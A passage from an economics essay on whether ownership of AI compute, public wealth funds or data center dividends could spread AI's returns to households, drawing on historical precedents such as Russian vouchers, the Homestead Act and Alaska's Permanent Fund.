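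All five are publicly traded, so their chips ultimately belong to shareholders. American share ownership is also very unequal. Duprey (2026), in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*, reports Federal Reserve data for the second quarter of 2026. Including shares in private companies, the richest 1% of households held $32.9 trillion in company shares and mutual funds, or roughly $25 million per household, and the poorer half held $374 billion, or about $5,600 per household. The top tenth own 88% of household stock held outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*.

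### Four ways an equal start becomes unequal

Some households never get a stake. An offer to sell people machines excludes those without savings or credit, and a hosting deal excludes those without a suitable house, much as rooftop solar did. Removing these barriers may not be enough. Anyone with a bank account and a phone can buy a few dollars of stock, yet only 19.0% of American families owned stocks directly in 2025, as Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, reports. That share had fallen, while the typical holding among those families had jumped 83% to $30,000. (Many more families own stock through a retirement account.)

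Households that need money sell assets. CSIS expects long spells of white-collar unemployment to make families draw down their savings and retirement accounts. They could also sell their stakes in AI, to people who still had money to spare. The sellers might at least get a good price, since AI stakes should be worth more if AI is replacing a lot of workers.

Large owners often earn more per dollar and can afford to reinvest their earnings. In computing, they get cheaper chips and loans and keep their machines busier. The economist Thomas Piketty found a similar gap among American university endowments. From 1980 to 2010, Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2% a year after inflation, while colleges with less than $100 million earned 6.2%. What people own also matters. Since 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1% of Americans has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown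 68% (Osmonbekov, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in inequality mainly to stock market gains. Large owners have little advantage in a broad share fund, where someone with $1,000 earns nearly the same percentage as someone with $1 million.

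The marketplace that finds the customers can take much of the profit. In the good year from the earlier example, it took $1,009 of the gaming computer's rent. That is nearly as much as the $1,143 the owner had left before tax, and the marketplace didn't have to buy a GPU. If one marketplace had most of the customers, it could raise its cut, and owners would have few other ways to find renters.

A household that owns physical machines can also lose its stake without selling anything, because GPUs lose their value so quickly. Only families that can afford to save for the next machine remain owners.

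### An example with 100 households

Suppose 100 households each receive a stake of $10,000. Ten of them use other savings to buy more stakes, run their machines as one fleet, and earn 8% a year. The other 90 would also earn 8%, but higher costs for hardware, loans and idle time take 3 percentage points and a platform takes another 2, leaving them 3%. Everyone reinvests what they earn. Each year 5% of the remaining small owners run into trouble and sell their whole stake to the ten. These numbers are invented, though the general direction of the gap in returns is not.

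| What changes | Share of the ten after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 80% |
| 40 of the 90 never get a stake | 58% | 82% |
| The platform charges nothing | 50% | 75% |
| Small owners have the same costs as large ones | 49% | 73% |
| Both of these, so everyone earns 8% | 46% | 68% |
| Nobody sells | 15% | 22% |

After 20 years with nothing changed, each of the ten owns about $230,000 of computing. Of the 90 small owners, 32 still have a stake, worth $18,061 each, and 58 have none. The table leaves out the cash those 58 received when they sold.

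Stopping sales has by far the largest effect. In the first year, the small owners have $900,000 and sell about $46,000 of it to the ten. The ten have $100,000, so an extra 5 points of return brings them only $5,000. The gap in returns matters more later, when the ten have more wealth. Even with no sales, it would bring the ten to half of the total, but that would take 46 years.

The result also depends on who buys. If other small owners bought half of the stakes on sale, the ten would own 37% after 10 years and 61% after 20. Exclusion looks nearly harmless in the table because the table measures only the share of the ten, not the large loss to the 40 households that never got a stake.

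### A race to save before AI arrives

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models what people might do if they expected ownership to decide their future income. In the model, transformative AI speeds up economic growth and replaces all human workers at once. The total amount of labor stays the same, but AI now does it, and each household receives the earnings of part of this AI labor. Household $i$, with wealth $k_i$ on the day AI arrives, gets the share

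$$\frac{k_i^{\lambda}}{\sum_j k_j^{\lambda}}$$

The key parameter, $\lambda$, sets how strongly wealth affects the division. At $\lambda = 0$, every household gets the same amount. Maresca compares this to a government giving each household an AI worker that exactly replaces its own labor, which is close to what supporters of universal basic compute want. A household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more at $\lambda = 1$, 21% more at $\lambda = 2$, and 46% more at $\lambda = 4$.

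The effect is much stronger when wealth is very unequal. The second column of the table applies Maresca's formula to the household that owned 70% of the capital in the earlier economy of ten households. The other columns show the one-year interest rates Maresca calculates for the period before AI arrives, using forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and by the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

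| $\lambda$ | Rich household's share of AI labor | Interest rate, Cotra's forecast | Interest rate, Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 70% | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 98% | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because lenders give up capital that would have earned them a larger share of AI labor, and they want compensation for it. Households in the model save about 80% of what the economy produces. They gain nothing relative to one another, since they all start with the same wealth and save equally. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less. He also concedes that the savings rate is extreme and that real households would react less.

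The model can't show ownership becoming concentrated because its households are identical, but its results suggest how that could happen. A family that lives on its wages can't save 80% of them, while a rich family can save most of its income, so such a race would make real households more unequal. Higher interest rates would also hurt people who have to borrow. On a four-year loan for the $8,000 gaming computer, the yearly payment is $2,152 at 3% interest and $2,859 at 16%. The extra $707 would take most of the $857 that the computer earns after tax in a good year.

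Maresca thinks $\lambda$ may well be above 1, because the richest owners have more market power, but he offers no data. A value of 1 is a natural guess if people can buy shares in AI companies at the market price. A higher value requires the rich to get better terms, for example by investing in AI companies before they are listed. The model also fixes each household's share permanently on the day AI arrives, so a government that waited until then to spread ownership would be too late. This is a fairly strong assumption, since Maresca leaves out the possibility of building more AI labor later.

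### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

After communism, several governments gave their citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Starting in October 1992, Russia gave them to about 144 million people. Holders could bid for shares with a voucher, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles and usually sold for the equivalent of $20 or less. Consumer prices rose about ninefold in 1993, so many people who needed food or clothes had good reason to sell. More than 600 funds collected about 30% of the vouchers, and many of them later disappeared with their investors' money. At most companies, workers and managers together got a majority of the shares on favorable terms, and managers then bought out many of the workers.

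In 2005 the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated that 22 business owners controlled about 40% of Russian industry. Vouchers were only part of the cause, and Russia would probably have had oligarchs even if nobody had sold a voucher. In 1995 and 1996 the government let a few banks acquire large stakes in oil and metals companies very cheaply, in auctions separate from the voucher program.

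In Czechoslovakia, investment funds mattered more than sales by people in need. From 1991, an adult could pay about a quarter of a month's average wage for a booklet of 1,000 points to bid for shares. Interest was low until Harvard Capital and Consulting, a new firm unconnected to the university, promised people at least ten times their money if they handed over their points. About 6 million Czechs, more than three-quarters of all adults, took part in the first round. Most didn't want to choose among nearly 1,000 Czech companies, and funds received about 72% of the points. Roughly a dozen large groups, mainly run by banks, got more than half of the total.

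Citizens still owned the funds on paper, but the managers controlled the companies. Suppose a fund owned 20% of a factory, and its manager had the factory sell goods too cheaply to a trading company that the manager owned. If the factory lost $1 million this way, the fund's investors lost $200,000 and the manager gained $1 million. This was common enough that Czechs had a word for it, "tunneling". By the end of the 1990s, the largest shareholder in a typical privatized company held about half of the stock.

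A household with a stake in computing would face a similar danger if a company ran the machines for it. For example, the company could sell computing cheaply to its own AI business, and the household would notice only that its dividend was smaller. Both countries privatized before they had working stock market regulators. Most rich countries have such regulators today, so the same schemes would be harder to carry out there.

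### What became of homestead land

Under the Homestead Act, settlers made about 4 million claims, normally for 160 acres each, and received title on about 1.6 million. In the other 60% of cases, the settler gave up or failed to meet the conditions. The land was nearly free, but a settler needed several hundred dollars for tools, animals, a house and food until the first harvest. The law protected settlers by barring them from selling before they had title and barring creditors from seizing the land for debts incurred before then.

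After that, owners could sell or mortgage their farms, and many lost them when crop prices fell. In Nebraska, which had a lot of homestead land, tenants ran about 18% of farms in 1880 and 47% in 1930. The average American farm then grew from 155 acres in 1935 to 463 in 2022, when farms of 5,000 acres or more covered 42% of farmland.

These numbers are an inexact test of the Act because they include land that settlers bought from railroads, some tenants were young people renting from their parents, and tractors would have favored larger farms however the land had been distributed. Selling wasn't always a loss. Someone who sold 160 acres at $20 an acre received $3,200, several years' pay for a laborer. Still, the Act spread land among more than a million families for at least some years, which is a better result than that of Russia's vouchers. The land it distributed also lasts far longer than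 a GPU.

### Should people be able to sell their stakes?

Growiec and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to transfer a stake in universal basic capital or collect several, because otherwise its effect on inequality "would collapse". They don't model this. Their baseline assumes that capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now, so it can't show how quickly the rich would buy up stakes. The example of the 100 households supports their argument, since the ten have a share of 22% if nobody sells and 80% if people do, but it starts with a rather high rate of sales.

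A temporary ban on sales may only delay them. From 1887, the US government divided much of Native American tribes' land into family plots, which the owners could not sell for 25 years. Officials lifted the ban early for many owners. By 1934, Native owners had lost about 27 million acres, two-thirds of the land in these plots, through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud.

Alaska has a more encouraging precedent. In 1971, Congress settled Native land claims there by creating companies and giving shares in them to about 80,000 people. Shareholders could not sell until 1991. Before then, Congress extended the ban indefinitely unless a company's shareholders voted to end it, and the regional companies have kept it. People can leave their shares to their heirs or give them to close relatives. The ban has kept outsiders from buying the companies for more than 50 years, but the settlement gave no shares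 to children born after 1971. Some companies have since issued new shares to them, while in others they have to inherit shares or receive them as gifts.

The strongest objection to such a ban is that an asset people can't sell is worth less to them exactly when they need money. Suppose a family has a $10,000 credit card debt at 20% interest and a $10,000 stake that pays $500 a year. Selling the stake to pay off the debt would save the family $2,000 a year in interest and lose it $500 in income, so the ban costs it $1,500 a year. A bank wouldn't accept the stake as security for a cheaper loan either, because it couldn't sell the stake if the family failed to pay. Native families whose land remained under a ban on sales have had this problem getting mortgages for generations.

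People would also look for ways around the rule. American companies already pay accident victims a lump sum in exchange for years of future compensation payments, usually at a steep discount. A family that couldn't sell its stake might sell the next ten years of income from it on similar terms, so the law would have to restrict those deals too.

A milder rule would let people sell their stakes only to the institution that issued them, at a fair price, and the institution would pass the stakes on to newborns or others without one. A family in trouble would get its $10,000 and no large owner could buy the stake, but the family would still end up without one. The issuer could instead lend the family two or three years of the stake's income in advance at low interest, which would cover a car repair but not long unemployment. Either rule makes sense for shares or a claim on a fund, but forbidding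 people to sell an actual GPU would only force them to keep it as it lost value.

### Caps, pooled buying and rules for platforms

A cap restricts buyers instead of sellers. If no household could own more than three times the average stake, the ten households in the example could hold at most 30%. But sellers would get a lower price, because the cap would exclude the buyers with the most money. Large owners could also buy through relatives or employees, as German wind developers did when they recruited local "citizens". And a later government could drop the cap, as happened with Danish wind shares.

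A cap on how much compute each company can own would do less for households. If no company could own more than 10% of the world's AI compute, Google would have to sell the equivalent of about 3 million H100s. Other large companies would probably buy them, since few families could pay for the chips or house them. The cap might increase competition and lower prices for customers, which are good reasons to consider it, but it would not create many new owners.

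Pooled buying can reduce the cost gap, because a purchasing cooperative with thousands of members could negotiate better prices for machines and loans. It would do little about idle time or lack of access to the best chips. Even if it removed the whole cost gap, the ten would still own 73% after 20 years if sales continued, compared with 14% if sales were banned.

Rules for platforms could help owners keep more of what their machines earn. If the marketplace charged the gaming computer's owner 10% instead of 20%, the owner's profit before tax would rise by $505, or 44%. A legal limit on fees might backfire, because platforms have to check each owner's machine and handle complaints, and they could refuse small owners if the fees no longer covered that work. Making it easier to switch platforms would probably be safer. An owner with two years of reliable service on one marketplace usually has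 to start again without a record on another, where customers pay new owners less and audits are more frequent. Rules could require platforms to let owners take their record with them, and to treat owners' machines the same as their own when assigning jobs. The European Union already imposes similar duties on the largest online platforms under its Digital Markets Act.

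## Would a public fund or a local dividend spread the returns better?

A public fund could pay everyone without anyone having to buy a machine, and it would cost much less to run. But the funds that American politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026 would pay very little compared with a wage. The largest, Senator Bernie Sanders's, would pay each American about $1,000 a year, and a 5% government stake in OpenAI would pay about $6. Payments from data centers to their neighbors could be larger, but those neighbors may not be the people who lose work. Owning a machine gives a household more control than any of these schemes would, though a single machine provides little bargaining power.

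### What it takes to replace a wage

Suppose a worker loses a job that paid $60,000 a year and wants the same income from capital. At a 5% return, that takes a stake of

$$\frac{\$60{,}000}{0.05} = \$1.2\ \text{million}$$

Generating $60,000 a year takes $2 million in capital at a 3% return, or $600,000 at 10%. The translator from the earlier example, who lost $25,000 a year, would need $500,000 at a 5% return to replace that income.

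Giving $1.2 million to each of roughly 160 million American workers would take $192 trillion, about the total net worth of American households today. If AI replaced all those workers, the economy would probably have far more capital to share. Until then, a fund can make small payments to everyone or large payments to a few people.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would pay its returns to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents this and its other ideas as a starting point for discussion. AI companies would supply part of the initial money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Every citizen would have a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets", as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI may give US government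 5% stake*.

OpenAI named no amount, but in 2021 Altman had suggested that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares. He thought this and a similar tax on land could fund about $13,500 a year for each American adult within a decade.

The government stake in OpenAI under discussion in 2026 was much smaller, at 5%, the Financial Times reported in July. Altman first raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, and OpenAI might donate the shares. They might go into "Trump accounts", the new federal investment accounts for children. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give up similar stakes. None of the other developers had agreed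 to take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

NBC Palm Springs (2026) valued the stake at $42 billion and reported that a deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress. Divided among 342 million Americans, that is $123 each, which would pay about $6 a year at 5%. If the government gave the shares only to the country's roughly 73 million children, each child would have $575 of stock.

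### Sanders's 50%

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies, payable in shares. Broadband Breakfast reports that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business, and the public would get half of only the AI business.

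*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or $1,023 per American. An average household of 2.5 people would get about $2,560 without having to buy anything, which is three times what the gaming computer earns after tax in a good year. If every company covered by the bill gave only 5% of its shares, the figure OpenAI has discussed, the payment would be about $102 per person.

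The fund would have trouble raising cash for its payments. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, and the largest technology companies pay shareholders around 1% of their market value or less. To pay out 5% a year, the fund would probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would shrink from 50% of the companies to 30% after ten years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose faster than the fund sold, but the public would gradually lose its votes and its claim on later profits.

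Sanders's office also writes that if the companies lose value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would bear half of any fall in value, and the yearly payment would fall with it.

Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. An existing company would not escape the public's claim by moving, because a shareholder is entitled to dividends wherever the company operates. New companies are a larger problem, because investors who feared a second 50% tax would have good reason to start them in another country. The $7 trillion estimate also depends on share prices not falling in anticipation of the tax.

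Congress has not passed the bill. President Trump has said he is exploring ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies. Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers such a stake to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. The government already owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake it bought for $8.9 billion.

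### What Alaska pays its residents

Alaska has the longest record of paying people from a public fund. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests in stocks, bonds and property around the world. Since 1982, nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children, has received an equal dividend each year.

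Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 1982, a record $3,284 in 2022 (with a supplement for energy costs), and $1,000 again in 2025. The fund had more than $80 billion in 2025, or about $110,000 per resident, so a 5% payout would have been around $5,500 each. Residents got less than a fifth of that because the state uses most of the payout for its budget. *The economy runs on paychecks*, an essay that recommends Alaska's approach for AI, acknowledges that the fund has covered more than half of state government spending since 2018 and that politicians fight over the dividend every year.

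A single official can sharply reduce a public dividend. In 2016, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the state's dividend, cutting the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending, so residents have no guaranteed right to it.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect of Alaska's payments on total employment, but the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. Some people probably worked fewer hours, while residents' spending in local shops created jobs for others.

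Matthew Berman and Random Reamey at the University of Alaska estimated that the dividend keeps 15,000 to 25,000 residents above the poverty line. Its effect on inequality is less clear. A statistical analysis by Kozminski and Baek found that inequality rose with the dividend, perhaps because richer families can invest theirs. Another group found that police recorded 14% more substance-abuse incidents the day after the payment, but fewer property crimes over the following weeks.

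This evidence all comes from payments of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 to people who mostly have other income, so it is a poor guide to how people would live if they depended on a fund. Alaska's fund has had almost 50 years of oil money, and even a full 5% payout from it would replace only 9% of a $60,000 wage.

### Shares that companies give away

Anthropic and Elon Musk announced plans of their own within days of each other in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Musk promised one share of his company SpaceX to every child in America, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026). Even a share worth $1,000 would earn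 a child only $50 a year at a 5% return.

Anthropic's fund could pay each recipient much more because it doesn't have to pay everyone. The company mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" as one possible use of the fund, and harm to workers from AI as one example of a problem it might address. For every $1 trillion that Anthropic is worth, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion and could pay out $2.5 billion a year. That is $7 for each American, or $25,000 for each of 100,000 displaced workers. The translator could recover all her lost income if she were one of those workers.

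She would have no right to it, though. Anthropic would own the fund and decide whom to help. Someone would also have to determine who had lost work to AI, which is hard when the main losers seem to be young people whom nobody hired.

### Paying the neighbors

The same week, on October 21, Trump wrote that data center developers should pay a dividend to the communities where they build, to individual residents or to both. He argued that unpopular data centers "have become extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". He named no project, amount, eligibility rules or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026). Almazora (2026), in *Trump urges data centers to pay communities a ‘dividend’ for support*, pointed out that the midterm elections were two weeks away and opposition to data centers was growing.

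Residents don't always welcome such money. *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* (Collins, 2026) mentions an earlier offer of $10,000 that residents called a bribe. If that was a single payment, a family that invested it at 5% would earn $500 a year.

SpaceX offers residents near its Colossus data centers around Memphis half-price Starlink satellite internet instead of cash. The company, which merged with Musk's AI company xAI, faces lawsuits there over noise and air pollution. Tom's Hardware's *Starlink offers 50 percent discount, free hardware rental for residents* reports that a $55 plan costs residents $27.50 a month without the usual $10 monthly equipment fee, saving them $450 a year. People who move away lose the discount, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX offers half-price Starlink internet plans in Memphis to quell backlash*.

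TechSpot reports that about 2,000 people have subscribed since July, in a city with more than 250,000 households. If they all have that plan, the discount is worth a total of $900,000 a year, an average of $3.60 per Memphis household. A family that already has cheap cable or fiber gains nothing from it.

A cash dividend could be much larger, depending on how many people share it. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. If the operator paid residents 1% of that, or $85 million a year, each person would get about $140 in Memphis, which has some 610,000 people, but $8,500 in a rural county of 10,000.

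Residents have the most bargaining power before construction starts, when a refusal can still delay the project by years. After that, the company has little reason to keep paying unless a contract or a tax requires it to. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, collects roughly $900 million a year from them in local taxes, or about $2,000 per resident. The county uses the money to fund services and keep other taxes down. In effect, this is a data center dividend, though a family that owns an expensive house gains more from lower property taxes than a renter does.

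Developers choose data center sites for their power, land and permits, so there is no particular reason to expect the neighbors to be translators or unemployed graduates. A local dividend can compensate residents for noise, higher electricity prices or a spoiled view, but it is a poor remedy for lost wages because a translator in Boston gets nothing from a data center in Memphis.

### Owning part of the data center

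A town could ask for an ownership share of the data center when it negotiates a community agreement, a contract in which the developer promises local benefits. Suppose a town of 20,000 people gets 5% of a 100-megawatt center. At $17.6 million per megawatt, excluding chips, the stake is worth $88 million. If it returns 8% a year, it pays $352 per resident annually.

That assumes the developer gives the stake away. If the town borrows the $88 million at 6%, interest takes $264 per resident and leaves $88, before the town repays any of the loan. The town owes that interest even if the building stands empty. Danish wind developers had to offer neighbors shares at cost, and the residents with money bought them. If the town holds the stake for everyone, residents without money also benefit, but someone still has to pay for it.

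Communities without savings have bought large stakes in other infrastructure. In 2022, 23 First Nations and Métis communities in Alberta bought 11.57% of seven Enbridge oil pipelines for 1.12 billion Canadian dollars, with help from a provincial loan guarantee. A data center building with a long lease might support a similar loan, though the chips inside would be worse collateral.

The town would also need to check which company it owned a share of. A developer could put the building in one company and the chips in another, then charge the chip company a low rent. The town would own 5% of the building company, which would collect only that rent, while the profits from computing went to the chip company. A percentage of the site's total revenue would be harder for the developer to avoid, and a guaranteed minimum payment would be safer still.

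### Auctioning permits for robots and chips

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed by far the largest payment. Its *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", in which the US and China agree to delay AI much smarter than people until 2040. The authors stress that this is a recommendation and not a prediction. Under the plan, governments limit the number of AI chips and robots and auction permits for them. The US pays most of the proceeds to its adult citizens.

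An auction works because the limit makes each machine more valuable. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to build and would earn $250,000 over its life after running costs, in today's money. Competing buyers would bid up to about $200,000 for the permit. The government would get the extra profit that comes from scarcity, and the robot's owner would earn a normal return. If the government gave companies the permits for free, they would keep that extra profit.

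*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, quotes the plan's figures for 2032. The US would have at most 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s, about 250 times the world's current total. A robot permit would cost around $200,000, and the citizens' dividend would be $45,000 per person.

These figures are consistent. Production could grow up to fourfold a year, so about 60 million of the 80 million robots would be new. Their permits would bring in $12 trillion, or about $45,000 for each of some 270 million adults. That total is more than a third of current annual US output. The payment would reach $1 million a year by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. Adults outside the US and China would get $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035.

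In 2032, the $45,000 dividend would replace three-quarters of a $60,000 wage. It would need to replace that much because Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037 in the scenario. But the money depends on the American economy growing by about 80% a year. The reviewer expects 30% to 60%, and thinks a large shock to jobs could come in 2031, a year before that dividend. Rodriguez and Cox report the authors' own odds of something like Plan A happening as 5% to 20%, while TIMEWELL (2026) reports them as 3% to 15%.

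The limit also raises prices for consumers. Without it, factories would build more robots until each earned little more than it cost, permits would be worthless, and robots' work would be much cheaper. The limit is meant mainly to slow AI down for safety, and the revenue is a by-product, but that revenue could still distort later decisions about the limit. If 80 million permits sold for $200,000 each and 100 million would sell for only $150,000 each, raising the limit would cut the revenue from $16 trillion to $15 trillion. Voters who lived on the dividend might oppose the increase even if it was safe.

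### How the schemes compare

The table sets each payment against a wage of $60,000. Payments are per person unless it says otherwise.

| Scheme | Who gets it | Yearly payment | Share of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | All Americans | $6 | 0.01% |
| Starlink discount in Memphis | Nearby subscribers | $450 per household | 0.8% |
| Gaming computer, good year | Its owner | $857 per household | 1.4% |
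| Alaska's dividend, 2025 | Alaskans | $1,000 | 1.7% |
| Sanders's fund | All Americans | $1,023 | 1.7% |
| Hosting an XFRA node | Suitable homes | $1,080–1,800 per household | 1.8–3% |
| 1% of a gigawatt center's yearly cost, 10,000 residents | Neighbors | $8,500 | 14% |
| Plan A in 2032 | American adults | $45,000 | 75% |

A privately owned 16-GPU node could earn more than most of these, about $54,000 after tax in the good case, but only for a family that can risk $300,000. The owner of the gaming computer can lose $4,155 in a bad year, while someone with a claim on a public fund can lose the payment but no savings.

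Sanders's fund would own only AI companies, so its payments would rise and fall with one industry. That strengthens the insurance Korinek and Lockwood want, but a broader fund would be steadier and might not give up much return. According to the notes to a podcast interview, Buying Into the Singularity, two of Plan A's writers discuss why AI stocks might do worse than a broad index.

A fund is also much cheaper to run. Norway's, the world's largest, spends about 0.04% of its assets a year on management. At that rate, managing each American's $20,500 share of Sanders's fund would cost about $8 a year. The gaming computer's owner spends 28% of the rent it earns, or $1,409 a year, on the marketplace's fee, internet and repairs, and also has to look after the machine. A local dividend takes little more than a list of residents to run, while Plan A needs inspectors to count chips and robots in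 many countries.

Owning a GPU carries less political risk than relying on a public dividend. A governor can't veto the rent on someone's GPU the way Walker vetoed half of Alaska's dividend. But governments can tax machines, restrict them or change the rules on electricity prices, as California did for new solar owners. The market is a larger threat, since GPU rents can fall sharply even if policy doesn't change.

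### Would a government that owns AI shares regulate less?

A government that holds shares in an AI company loses money when it restricts that company. Axios points out that officials would have a "vested interest" when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The talks became public days after Washington had made such a decision, delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The size of the stake matters a lot. The federal government already takes up to 21% of companies' profits in tax, so it has a financial interest in OpenAI's success even without owning shares, and another 5% would add little to that. Under Sanders's plan, though, a safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and every American about $100 a year, a figure that opponents of the rule could use in advertisements.

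Sanders expects public ownership to have the opposite effect. The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, a seven-member commission that would vote the fund's shares and could block harmful decisions from inside the companies. This could work well if the commissioners cared more about safety than about the dividend, but a later president might nominate commissioners with other priorities.

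Government ownership could also weaken financial discipline. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* expects critics to argue that a government with shares would be more likely to bail OpenAI out. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects more broadly that the offer is a way to give everyone an interest in AI companies' profits, and that it is still too small to cover the damage if AI does what its makers predict.

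Nonvoting shares would stop officials from running the companies, but the government would still have a financial interest in them. Norway reduces this conflict by investing its fund only abroad, in companies it mostly doesn't regulate. The US could hardly copy that, since so many of the leading AI companies are American. Household owners would have the same conflict. A million families with loans on their GPUs would surely lobby against a rule that kept the machines idle, much as solar owners have defended net metering.

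### The case for owning the machine itself

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing income by how much control they give people over the capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. Gifts from rich owners give the least control. A basic income gives a little more, because citizens can vote for the politicians who tax companies. A public fund adds the state's votes as a shareholder, and universal basic capital lets people vote their own shares. People have the most control when each citizen owns physical equipment with a "kill switch" that can shut it down.

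Trammell and Ho use kill switches to explain why control might matter, though they don't recommend them. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed workers, who could strike. If robots do all the work, people who live on government checks have nothing to withhold, but people who own machines could switch the machines off, much as workers once went on strike.

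They themselves reply that this may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already pay pensions and disability benefits to millions of people whose work employers don't need, and those payments have lasted for generations. The reply is reasonable, but most voters today have jobs or expect a pension themselves, and nobody knows whether political support for such payments would survive if hardly anyone worked.

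A strike by GPU owners would also be weak. A million gaming computers have about 2% of the world's AI computing power. If their owners switched them off, customers would go elsewhere and rents would rise slightly, so each owner would be tempted to switch theirs back on. Unions deal with this problem through strike funds and picket lines, which are hard to organize among strangers. Hosts of XFRA or Sunrun nodes have even less bargaining power, because unplugging the machines would break their contracts.

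A state that wants people to have more control could give them cash instead of hardware. Trammell and Ho ask why it shouldn't do that and let people decide what to buy. An average-sized family that valued control enough could buy the $8,000 gaming computer by saving its payments from Sanders's fund for a little over three years. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might still make the choice itself: people may save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, and some assets are cheaper to manage together. The last reason favors a fund over machines, since a large fund can buy into private companies that won't deal with someone who has $1,000.

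Owning a machine gives a household access to AI that money can't always buy. If the big developers raised their prices, banned some users or shut a model down, a household with its own GPU could keep running an openly published model. The translator could keep working with it, and nobody else would see her clients' documents. A yearly check would help her pay a higher price but would not get her past a ban. But she needs only one machine for this, perhaps a laptop she already has, and it doesn't have to earn anything.
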